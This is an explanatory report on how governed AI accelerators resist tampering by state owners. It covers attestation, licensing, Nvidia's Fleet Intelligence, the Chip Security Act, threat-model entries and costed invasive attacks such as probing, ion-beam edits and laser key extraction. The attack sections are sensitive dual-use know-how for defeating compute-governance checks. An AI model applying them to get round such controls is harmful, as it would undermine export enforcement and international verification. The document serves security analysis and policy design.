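# Tamper resistance of governed AI chips against state attackers

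## What a governed AI chip protects and what tampering would undo

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). The United States restricts exports of the most capable accelerators to China and some other countries. Smugglers have carried many there anyway, and researchers and lawmakers have proposed building part of the enforcement into the chips. A governed chip is an accelerator with a built-in mechanism that reports, limits or licenses its use.

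A chip's governance mechanism works against the wishes of the chip's owner, who has physical possession of it. Tamper resistance is how much money, time and skill it takes to defeat a protection, either physically or through software. A state attacker, meaning a government that holds the chips and commands semiconductor laboratories, engineers and factories, has far more of these resources than a private smuggler, but the products and bills of 2026 mainly address smugglers.

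### From the die to the server

The die at the centre of an accelerator is a piece of silicon roughly three centimetres across with tens of billions of transistors. Most of its area does arithmetic. A small part handles security, and typically contains a small separate processor, a read-only memory with the first instructions the chip runs, and a bank of fuses. The fuses are one-time switches in which the factory records values such as a serial number or a secret key.

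The die shares a package with several stacks of thin memory dies, and a base layer carries thousands of short wires between the die and the stacks. The package sits on a board alongside voltage regulators, connectors and usually a flash memory chip that stores the firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the accelerator. A common server design connects eight accelerators to one or two ordinary processors, network cards and a small management computer.

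A secret that never leaves the die is much harder to get at than one that crosses the board. The finest wires on the die are tens of nanometres wide and reaching them takes a laboratory, while many of those on the board are visible to the naked eye. A designer who puts part of the mechanism in a separate component therefore gives the owner a connection to attack.

### Signatures, secure boot and attestation

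Nearly everything a governed chip does depends on digital signatures. A signer has a private key s and a public key p, and nobody can work out s from p with any practical amount of computing. To sign a message m, the signer computes σ = Sign(s, m). Anyone can then run Verify(p, m, σ), which accepts only if the holder of s produced σ and m has not changed by a single bit. A state attacker will usually have more success stealing the private key, or stopping the check from running, than trying to break the mathematics.

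Secure boot uses signatures to check the chip's firmware at start-up. Code in the read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite, loads the first piece of firmware from flash memory and checks the maker's signature on it. That piece runs only if it passes, and then checks the next one in the same way. The owner can write anything into the flash memory, but altered firmware will fail the check. Old firmware with a known flaw will still pass, because its signature is still valid. To prevent the owner from reinstalling such firmware, which is called rollback, the chip also needs a record of the lowest version it may accept, stored where the owner cannot reset it to an earlier version.

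Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, firmware and configuration. A remote verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes short fingerprints of its firmware and settings ("measurements"), then signs them together with the random number using its device key, a secret key unique to that chip. Including the random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. The verifier checks the signature, checks the maker's certificate that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the measurements with the expected values. Attestation covers only what the chip measures, so it will not reveal a wire that somebody cut or added after the chip left the factory unless a sensor makes the change measurable.

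A chip can store its device key permanently in fuses, where an attacker can find it even when the power is off. A physical unclonable function (PUF) instead derives the key from manufacturing variation. In one common kind, the chip reads a block of memory cells just after power-on, when each cell has settled at 0 or 1 according to tiny mismatches between its transistors. The pattern differs between chips and largely repeats on the same chip. Some bits flip from one start to the next, so the chip also stores correction data that lets it derive the same key every time. With a PUF, the key exists only while the chip is running, but it is then held in ordinary circuits, and an attacker who learns it does not need to physically clone the chip.

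### The assets behind every safeguard

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sketched how these parts could make up a governed chip. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would contain a hardened security module, which would check that the firmware is valid and up to date. Where a regulator requires an operating licence, the module would also check that the chip holds a current one. The maker or the regulator would renew the licence periodically. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. The report pointed out that much of this already exists on commercial chips for other purposes, such as keeping unauthorised applications off a phone.

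Location reports, licences, usage meters and attestation look like separate safeguards, but they draw on the same few assets.

| Asset | What relies on it | What the owner gains by defeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | Attestation, location reports, signed meter readings | False reports in the chip's name, from any computer |
| Verified firmware | Every function that firmware carries out | Control over what the chip measures, counts and enforces |
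| Trustworthy counter or clock | Licence expiry, usage totals, the bar on old firmware | A licence that never runs out, understated use, or a return to flawed firmware |
| Blocking logic | Licences and every other limit on use | Full use of the chip with no licence at all |
| Link between an identity and one physical chip | Attestation, location reports, licences, inventories | A genuine identity that answers for a different chip |

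One way to verify a chip's location depends on keeping its device key secret. A server at a known place, called a "landmark", sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after t seconds puts the responder within ct/2 of the landmark, where c is the speed of light. Ten milliseconds means at most 1,500 km, or about 1,000 km if the signal travels through optical fibre. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. However, the method locates whatever holds the key, which may not be the chip. If the owner has copied the key to an ordinary computer near the landmark, that computer can send the signed reply, and the chip could be on another continent.

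A licence is a signed message stating that chip N may run until time T, and the chip needs only the issuer's public key to check it. Extracting the chip's secrets therefore does not let the owner forge a licence, though it may help the owner obtain one if the issuer grants licences based on attestations that the owner can fake with a stolen key. To run the chip without a valid licence, the owner has to replace the public key, skip the check, hold back the clock or bypass the blocking logic.

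The clock is hard to protect. A chip without a battery can't keep time when the power is off, and the server that could supply the time belongs to the owner. A licence could cover a fixed number of operations rather than a period of time. The chip would stop when it reached that number and resume when a new licence arrived. This replaces the clock with a counter, which must keep its value when the power is off and count in only one direction. A usage meter needs the same counter, plus the device key to sign the total.

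An owner can break the link between a chip and its identity without learning any secret key, which makes this link easy to overlook. If the identity is held in a separate component on the board, the owner may be able to move that component to another board, or leave it responding to identity checks in an approved data centre while the accelerator runs elsewhere. Storing the key on the same die as the computing circuits, or deriving it from a physical unclonable function (PUF) there, makes this much harder.

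A stolen device key normally compromises one chip, so an owner who wants to compromise 100,000 chips may have to steal 100,000 keys. But a flaw in the read-only start-up code, or theft of the maker's own signing key, can compromise every chip of that design. This is a class break, a successful attack that the attacker can reuse on every device of the same kind with little extra effort.

There is disagreement over whether the blocking logic should exist at all. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in. The objection has some merit, since anyone who controls the licensing system, including a thief or saboteur, can stop a fleet of chips by withholding licences. CNAS had argued that on-chip governance needs no secret back door, since a licence requirement can be open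 and known to the buyer. That answers the objection about secrecy better than the one about vulnerability. Without blocking logic, however, a governed chip can only report on its owner.

### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance makes an attack difficult. Tamper evidence means that an attack leaves a trace that a later check can find. Tamper response is an automatic reaction to a detected attack, such as erasing keys or disabling the chip. A protection can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a paper seal offers almost no resistance but may still give good evidence of tampering.

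Tamper evidence, response and resistance each have a weakness against a state attacker. Evidence helps only if someone inspects the chip, and a government can refuse inspectors entry. Response needs a working sensor and power at the moment of attack, whether in the chip or in an enclosure around it, and a false alarm can ruin an expensive accelerator. Resistance on its own only delays the attacker. CNAS recommended first making chips tamper-evident, which it said might be enough where occasional physical inspection is possible, and then hardening later generations towards full "tamper-proofing" so that inspections matter less.

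No test can establish that a chip is "tamper-proof", because the tester would have to rule out every attack at every budget, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. A laboratory can report whether a particular team, with particular equipment and a certain number of sample chips, extracted the key in a certain number of weeks. Such results can support a claim about cost to break and time to break, meaning the money and calendar time needed to defeat the protection on a stated number of chips. An advantage of such a claim is that it can be shown to be wrong. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years, but that is an estimate of the defender's effort, not the attacker's.

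### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre chips, is the nearest thing to a governance mechanism on current accelerators. In a May 2026 technical post, Nvidia described an open-source program that the customer installs on each server. The program reads data on power, temperature, faults and configuration and sends it to a cloud service, without changing anything on the machine. For attestation, it collects measurements signed by the GPU, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware. The checks run daily or on demand.

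The service offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two newest of the three chip generations it supports. It only monitors the older Hopper chips. This limit seems to come from the service rather than the hardware, since Intel lists Hopper's H100 among the GPUs that its own attestation service supports.

Nvidia's post does not explain how the service locates a chip. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* cited an Nvidia official who described a method based on communication delays to Nvidia-run servers. The method relied on the GPU's confidential-computing functions, which shield data from the machine's operator and have been physically attacked.

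Nvidia's monitoring software was voluntary when it launched in December 2025. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, noted that it could not disable a GPU and that operators could decline to take part, which made it a weak control on smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that Nvidia later required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status.

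On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the company will require some cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing ("neoclouds") to use the tool, so that they can show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia also promised site checks after delivery and said the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start or how audits would check location, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no penalties for refusal. The number of enrolled GPUs is a poor measure of diversion, because a smuggler would not enrol the chips.

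None of this is a claim that the chip can withstand a hostile owner. Nvidia's post promises a configuration that is "untampered with", but the check it relies on is a comparison with reference values, and the post discusses neither physical attack nor an owner who wants to deceive the service. CNAS wrote in 2024 that commercial versions of these technologies were "not typically designed" to defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Neither document is a threat model, which is a vendor's list of the attacks it undertakes to stop, so they do not settle the question for every accelerator on sale. Anyone judging a particular chip should ask for its threat model and check whether it counts the owner as an attacker. Unless it does, the safe assumption is that the vendor does not promise protection against the owner.

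### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US House in May 2025, would turn some of this into law. A committee voted 42 to 0 in its favour on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The later *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a Michigan congressman's proposed addition to the annual defence bill, shows how the scheme would work.

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported data-centre AI chips come with a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The term covers location checks by timed signal, periodic on-site audits, and declarations by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. The audits and declarations need no security in the chip itself. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security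 Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objected that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which would give a dishonest owner time to move chips.

Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, the department would next have to assess further safeguards, including methods that prevent tampering. Huizenga's text calls for an analysis of how susceptible those methods are to manipulation and an estimate of the cost of tampering with chips or circumventing the safeguards at scale. The department could then require the enhanced mechanisms within two more years, so Rehman calculated that they might arrive about four years after the law. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a block on operation outside a set area) or any location check that needs hardware changes. In the March version that Rehman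 quoted, the final rule "includes" a duty to report failed checks and evidence of tampering, but in Huizenga's text it only "may include" one.

The bill was close to passage in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cited unnamed sources who said that Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it, with minimal changes, to the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package.

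The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking mandates potentially infeasible. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, as saying that Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, verified before a chip could connect. To stop an unlicensed chip from computing, and not just from joining a network, that check will need the blocking logic that Nvidia says its chips do not and should not have.

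## Stating which attacker the chip must withstand, at what scale and for how long

The licence check that Foster proposes might hold for years against a cloud company and for only a few months against a government with its own chip factories. Anyone who specifies a governed chip therefore has to say which owner it must withstand. A usable requirement is one that a test or an inspection could show a design to fail, and it needs five entries:

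1. who holds the chips
2. what access and tools they have
3. how many chips they must alter for it to matter
4. whether they must stay undetected
5. how long the protection must last

### Who holds the chips

Commercial chip security mostly assumes that the people holding the hardware will not attack it. One example is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that shields code and data from other software on the machine. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), written for blockchain applications, pointed out that users of today's TEEs must trust both the manufacturer and anyone with physical access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies against the most capable states, noted that commercial threat models for accelerators also exclude physical attacks.

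Owners differ in how much they want to cheat and how openly they would do it. CNAS distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and defined an adversary as anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including a company evading regulation. In the minimally adversarial setting, the owner has little reason to attack.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) applies the other two settings to states. It covers the flexHEG, a proposed design that seals an accelerator in a secure enclosure with a second processor that checks how the accelerator is used. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection, while an overt adversary breaks its commitments openly. A government can move from one setting to another while keeping the same chips. The first entry should therefore describe the worst relationship the designer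 expects during the chips' working life, which may be much worse than the relationship at the time of sale.

### Access and tools

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted attackers into three tiers and proposed a standard of protection for each.

| Attacker | Attacks within reach | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Altering weakly protected firmware, disguising workloads, exploiting flaws in the licence check | Cheating costs more than complying |
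| Well-resourced private groups in permissive countries | The above, plus reading keys through power use or radiation, and disturbing the supply voltage to defeat a licence check | Cheating costs more than complying |
| States with semiconductor laboratories | The above, plus opening chips, probing and rewiring their circuits, reverse-engineering whole designs, and planting backdoors during production | An attack leaves evidence that others can later find |

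Attackers in each tier can also use the methods of the tiers below. A state with an ion-beam laboratory will still exploit a firmware flaw if it finds one, because that is cheaper. A requirement that lists only laboratory attacks would miss the most likely route.

Ansari considers a backdoor planted in a whole production run the more serious threat from states, arguing that probing or rewiring thousands of chips one at a time is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". This judgement has no costed estimate behind it and depends on what the state would pay.

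*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, grades attackers by "operational capacity", meaning roughly the people, time, money and prior access behind an operation. Thiergart and colleagues, who took their security levels from RAND, describe the most capable attacker as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The operation can also use state infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades. If it aimed to alter 1,000 chips, it could spend up to $1 million on each. That is far more than an accelerator costs, but a government that wants a secret AI programme may not limit its spending to the chips' market value.

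RAND's scale describes outsiders trying to steal a trained model from the company that made it. A state that owns the chips does not have to break in anywhere, so it can spend its whole budget on defeating the chip's protections.

### What a semiconductor industry adds

Chip makers run failure-analysis laboratories to find out why their products stop working. The instruments they use to find faulty wires can also expose wires meant to stay hidden. A focused ion beam, a beam of charged atoms that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, can repair a circuit or bypass a security check. A state with a chip industry already has these machines and the people who operate them, so foreign intelligence agencies would learn little from seeing it buy another.

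Spare chips matter almost as much, because engineers who develop a physical attack usually ruin many samples before it works. In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) proposed that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. They also suggested that each device log the periods when it was off, so that inspectors could ask the owner to explain them.

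Without checks on disposal, an owner could explain missing chips as ordinary breakdowns. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 Nvidia H100s, which had 466 interruptions. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues. Many of those interruptions will not have left a chip dead, but without disposal checks, a fleet of 100,000 with a failure rate of only 1% a year would still give its owner 1,000 chips a year to take apart.

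Process knowledge shortens the work, because an engineer who has laid out similar circuits knows where a designer is likely to put the key storage and which layers to remove first. The advantage is greater if the state helped to design or make the protection, which it might insist on before agreeing to use it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that steers the enclosure towards a design vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. They think defenders would find such flaws very hard to rule out.

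A state can recruit insiders to get what it cannot get by attacking the chip in a laboratory. An employee of the chip's maker might hand over design files or, worse, the keys that authorise firmware and licences. Aarne and Petrie propose screening factory staff for ties to intelligence agencies. This is sensible, but a state can also recruit people after they have passed the screening.

### How many chips must be altered

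The number of devices a state must compromise depends on what it wants to do. According to Aarne and Petrie, copying a powerful AI model out of a governed system may take only one. A few would be enough to break rules on how a model is adapted or used, at least on a small scale, while breaking rules on the development of new models would take a large number. Petrie and Aarne estimate that escaping licensing altogether would take thousands or millions of accelerators. A requirement that covers several of these violations needs a separate number for each.

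The entry should also count the altered chips that the state can use, however it obtained them, and exclude those it ruins while learning an attack. If a physical attack destroys 50 chips and reveals the device key of a 51st, the state has compromised one chip, unless it also finds a class break, which would work on other chips of the same design.

### Detection or prevention

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of agreement that flexHEGs could support. Under a verification agreement, the devices produce trustworthy statements about what the accelerators have done, and governments respond to any violation by other means. Under an enforcement agreement, the devices themselves block forbidden uses.

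Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is sufficient for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. A state in a verification agreement wants the others to believe it is complying, so the risk of being caught deters it. Evidence will not deter a state that no longer minds being caught. For guarantees about future use, the enclosure should therefore also respond to tampering by permanently disabling the accelerator before the attacker can bypass the checks or extract the keys.

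#### A state that cheats secretly

A state could sign an agreement, admit inspectors and still secretly alter some of its chips. Petrie and Aarne think such an operation could involve hundreds of specialists, compared with the dozens of employees behind Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Any of those specialists might reveal the operation, and inspectors might find any of the altered chips. An inspection works only if signs of tampering survive the state's attempts to repair them and an outside inspector examines an altered chip before the state can remove it. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a registry of each device's owner and location, along with random inspections and tamper-resistant cameras.

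Evidence of tampering seems to be enough for violations that take many chips, but not for those that take only one. Inspectors are unlikely to find a single altered device among thousands, and if they find it months later, the model has already been copied and taken. Petrie and Aarne's condition about a "large number" of devices leaves this case out, so anyone who relies on their argument should check that the violation needs many chips.

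They consider security sufficient if the drawbacks of cheating outweigh the benefits "for most actors in most circumstances". That is less reassuring when the requirement concerns one particular state. Their precedent is also weak. They credit the Biological Weapons Convention with making secret violations less worthwhile through impromptu inspections, but the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme while it was a party.

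Evidence must also arrive early enough for others to act on it. Petrie and colleagues report a simple game-theoretic model in which an agreement is stable if the other parties would detect a breach soon enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning an AI race at or below 75%. The result assumes that the parties see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from uncoordinated development and value winning less than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement.

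A stripped-down calculation gives much the same thresholds. Let the agreement be worth 1, winning 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe 0. With a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, a state that breaks the agreement can expect

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

which is about what it would get by staying in. If slow detection raised its chance of winning to 95%, cheating would be worth 1.28 and the agreement would probably collapse. If fast detection lowered the chance to 50%, cheating would be worth only 0.68. Nobody knows the real values, and a government may not reason this way at all. But the calculation shows why a requirement needs a deadline for detection: the same evidence can deter a state if it comes in three months and be useless if it comes in three years.

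#### A state that breaks the agreement openly

If the state expels the inspectors and announces that it will use its chips as it pleases, evidence of tampering would only confirm what it has already said. Petrie and Aarne expect that the state could put thousands of experts to work, either finding a flaw that defeats the mechanism on every chip or building a production line to disable it chip by chip.

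A tamper response makes attacks more expensive because each failed attempt destroys an accelerator, but a state with a large fleet can tolerate many failures. If its method worked on one chip in five, it would lose 4,000 chips to obtain 1,000 usable ones, and its success rate would probably improve with practice. Even a tamper response would therefore mostly delay such an attacker.

Expiring permissions can add to its effect. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the device could block the accelerator unless it receives regular firmware updates, for example every three months. If the other governments withheld the next update, the state would soon be able to use only the chips whose protection it had defeated.

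Prevention also has drawbacks. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might plant a backdoor in the disabling mechanism to damage its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie concede that the mechanism cannot bind a state with its own semiconductor industry forever, because such a state can start making accelerators without it. But they point out that the exit would be gradual and give others a chance to react. They also think prevention would still require inspections, because they doubt that anyone could trust the enclosures to resist attack unsupervised.

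The choice between detection and prevention therefore depends mainly on the fourth entry, whether the state must stay undetected. Ansari takes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as the model for dealing with states, and concludes that the right standard is for tampering to leave detectable evidence. That standard is reasonable for a state that wants to stay in the agreement, but if the state is prepared to leave, the designer has to specify how long the chips must resist tampering after the inspectors have gone.

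### How long the protection must last

Evidence of tampering must last until someone checks for it. If the chip is meant to prevent tampering, its protection must hold until the chips no longer matter. The designer must then allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet, because firmware updates after sale can't change a chip's circuits.

Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI suggesting that older accelerators stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. This period would be longer if growth in computing power slowed. Older chips can still run and adapt existing models after that, so a requirement that covers those uses should set a longer period.

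### A running example

Later sections use the following invented case to test each kind of protection. A state has agreed with other governments to limit how it uses its AI chips, and an international body checks that it complies.

| Entry | Requirement in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | A state with its own semiconductor industry, which keeps 100,000 accelerators in declared data centres that it runs |
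| Access and tools | Unlimited physical access between inspections, failure-analysis laboratories, chip engineers, insiders, and up to $1 billion |
| Chips that matter | 1,000 altered accelerators, or 1% of the fleet, are a serious violation |
| Secrecy | The state wants to remain in the agreement, so it must stay undetected |
| Duration | The inspecting body must notice within 90 days |

A chip counts as altered if it can run outside the agreed limits or report falsely. This applies whether the state changed the silicon, the firmware or the surrounding server, or copied the device key to another computer. The 90 days begin when the state alters the thousandth chip.

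A thousand accelerators running for 90 days provide 90,000 chip-days, nearly four-fifths of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. According to Petrie and Aarne, that run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s over 56 days, or about 115,000 chip-days. Chips more recent than the H800 also do more work per day. If the violation went unnoticed for a year, the state would have 365,000 chip-days.

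The deadline does not cap the total misuse, because the state can begin slowly. If it altered ten chips a week, it would take almost two years to reach 1,000, and the first chips would have been running outside the limits throughout. A stricter requirement could add a second limit with fewer chips and a longer deadline.

In an open variant of the example, the state expels the inspectors on a known date and keeps the fleet. The 90-day deadline no longer applies, since there is nothing left to discover. The requirement then must specify how many usable chips the state may have after three months, a year and four years.

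## Judging resistance to opening and probing the chip

The state in the running example can take any of its 100,000 accelerators to a laboratory and open it. An invasive attack opens the package and reads or alters the silicon. The state only has to read the chip to learn the device key, but to run the chip without a licence it has to change the circuit and leave the chip working.

Whether the chip survives also matters when the state steals its key. If the state destroys a chip to get the key, it can still decrypt data meant for that chip, such as a trained model, and make the chip seem present in a remote check, but it has one fewer accelerator. To use an accelerator secretly while an ordinary computer answers remote checks in its place, the state needs both the key and a working chip.

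### What each technique can reach

Most of the prices below come from two sources. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson, 2020) covers smartcards and other small security chips. In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*, Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues (2021) read stored data through the back of three chips. A leading-edge accelerator would probably cost more to attack than these chips.

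| Technique | What it reads or changes | Equipment and typical cost | Does the chip survive? | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the package | Nothing by itself, but it exposes the die | Basic chemistry laboratory and microscope; the cheapest step | Usually | Package or enclosure that detects opening |
| Imaging the layers | Circuit layout and some permanently stored data | Electron microscope and etching tools; about $0.30 per logic gate from a commercial service | No | A different key in every chip |
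| Probing wires | Signals on a wire while the chip runs | Microscope with fine needles, available second-hand | Often, once the attacker has practised on other samples | Shield over the wires, encrypted signals |
| Editing with a focused ion beam | Cuts and connects wires | Ion-beam workstation; about $100 an hour to rent | If the edit succeeds | Shield, redundant circuits |
| Reading by laser through the back | Which transistors are on, and so the stored bits | $100,000 to $1 million, or about $300 an hour with an operator | Normally | Opaque back coating that detects its own removal |

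Opening the package is cheap, but *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) warned that it can destroy the chip and the data in it.

To image a chip, engineers remove its layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. Software then reconstructs the circuit from the images. At the price in the table, doing this for a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates costs $30,000. A whole accelerator with 80 billion transistors, at four transistors per gate, would cost $6 billion. But the state only needs the part that handles security, which would cost $300,000 if it had a million gates.

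Chip makers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. Researchers have imaged fairly dense circuits. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering, cites a study that extracted the design of the transistors and their immediate connections from a 14 nm chip.

An electron microscope can also read stored data. According to Anderson, in 2016 three researchers found a way to read the whole permanent memory of a typical smartcard with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits. Fuses become readable once the layers above them are gone. Anderson thought this was of limited interest when every device has a different key, because the attack destroys the device.

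An attacker probes a chip by placing a fine needle on a wire and recording the data that passes through it while the chip runs. Attackers usually target the bus, the set of wires that carries data between the processor and its memory. A recording from a single bus wire can be enough to reconstruct a key, unless the chip disguises its calculations.

A focused ion beam is the main tool for changing a chip. It can bring a buried signal to the surface, where a needle can touch it. It can also cut the wire that signals a failed licence check, or connect that wire permanently to the value that means "passed".

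Laser methods avoid the wiring altogether. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about one micrometre, so a laser can reach the transistors through the back of the die. A memory cell holds its bit in two pairs of transistors, and which of the transistors conduct depends on whether the bit is 0 or 1. Krachenfels and colleagues used two methods to tell them apart:

- In thermal laser stimulation, the laser warms one spot at a time while the attacker measures the chip's power consumption. It rises slightly at certain transistors, and their positions reveal the bit.
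- In laser logic state imaging, the attacker makes the supply voltage ripple at a known frequency. Conducting transistors imprint that frequency on the reflected light, and the others hardly do.

Both methods work only if the stored data doesn't change during the scan. An attacker can keep it constant by stopping the chip's clock, and *Chypnosis* (2025) describes attacks on static data that work by lowering the supply voltage. A third optical method needs no laser because it detects the faint light that transistors give off when they switch. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (November 2026) used this light to decide where to aim a laser that re-enabled a locked debugging function on the RP2350 microcontroller.

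### Shields on the die

In 1995 the chip maker STM began covering smartcard chips with a shield, a thin sensor wire that zigzags across the top metal layer. If somebody breaks or shorts the wire, the chip detects this at the next power-up and overwrites its keys. Anderson reported that shields can greatly raise the cost of an attack, but he considered it straightforward to bypass one with an ion beam while the power is off.

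*Defense-in-Depth* (2019) advised designers to plan a shield around the beam's aspect ratio, which is the depth of a hole divided by its diameter. A beam with a ratio of 10 needs a hole at least half a micrometre wide to reach a wire 5 micrometres down. Shield wires packed closer together than that leave no room for the hole, so the attacker has to cut at least one and repair it. Better beams drill narrower holes, so a shield that is fine enough when the chip goes on sale may be too coarse five years later.

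*Defense-in-Depth* judged almost all existing defences against probing impractical for high-end chips because they take up too much area and slow the chip too much. A designer could reduce the added area and slowdown by shielding only the small security area of an accelerator, but a shield on the front does not protect against an attack from the back. In 2019 the paper reported no known effective defence against attacks from the back. Two years later, Krachenfels and colleagues knew of no active back coating that was ready for mass production.

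### A shielded chip broken by one person

In early 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, showed that he could read the data inside one of Infineon's flagship security chips. Computers used the chip as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which guards encryption keys. *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) identified the chip as the SLE 66 CL PE.

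Tarnovsky dissolved the package, got past the shield and placed needles on the data bus, where he recorded unencrypted instructions. He also had to avoid traps in the chip's software that would have shut it down. The work took six months according to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, and about nine according to Wilson. Tarnovsky used up many chips and needles, and paid $350 an hour to use an electron microscope.

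The two accounts also differ on how Tarnovsky got past the shield. CBS News described him removing layers of mesh wiring, while Wilson wrote that he tapped the bus without disturbing the mesh. He may have done both, on different samples. Tarnovsky (2010) wrote in his slides that getting past a mesh most likely requires edits with an ion beam.

Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, that it took great skill, and that "you are just attacking one computer". This reasoning holds for a stolen laptop but not for a state with many identical chips. Tarnovsky said the technique would work on the whole family of Infineon chips with the same design, and that most of his time had gone into learning how to do it. A state would have to learn the technique only once and would then repeat the attack on its other chips.

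### Reading keys without knowing the layout

Tarnovsky had to work out where to put his needles. Krachenfels and colleagues automated the equivalent step for laser attacks. They wrote hundreds of random keys into a practice chip and took a laser image of the memory each time. They then trained neural networks to classify each bit of the key as 0 or 1 from the image, without a manual search for the relevant memory cells. In principle, an attacker then needs only one or a few images of another chip of the same type to read its unknown key.

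The team's cost estimates assume a rented microscope at $300 an hour:

| Target | Process | Images | Microscope time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key memory of a Xilinx chip (256-bit key) | 20 nm | 50 | 1.7 hours | $509 |
| Microcontroller memory, empty except for the key (512 bits) | 180 nm | 100 | 22 hours | $6,500 |
| The same memory, with random data around the key | 180 nm | 800 | 173 hours | $52,000 |
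| Registers of an Intel chip (16 bits) | 60 nm | 50 | 2.2 hours | $667 |

Some of these figures are too low for a complete key, because they are based on the number of images from which a network learned a single bit. The team used at least 100 images to locate every key bit in the Xilinx chip, and 300 for the nearly empty microcontroller memory.

Once the networks are trained, imaging the next chip takes 2 to 13 minutes and costs $10 to $65 in microscope time. That would be close to a class break if the networks worked on other chips, but the team did not try them on a second chip. They tested the networks on images that were not used in training, from chips whose contents they had set, and expected differences between chips to matter less than measurement noise.

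The method also requires the attacker to write different keys into the practice chip. Krachenfels and colleagues conceded that it cannot extract keys that the factory writes permanently, such as a device key in fuses. It can still target other keys that the chip decrypts and places in ordinary registers. A state might get around the limit by obtaining blank development samples from an insider, or by reverse-engineering the security area to find the registers through which the device key passes. The second approach would also work on a key derived from a PUF.

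Masking, a common defence that splits the key into two random-looking halves, gave limited protection. In a preliminary test on images of the Xilinx chip, the networks learned to combine the halves and recovered every bit the team tried. Results on the microcontroller were mixed.

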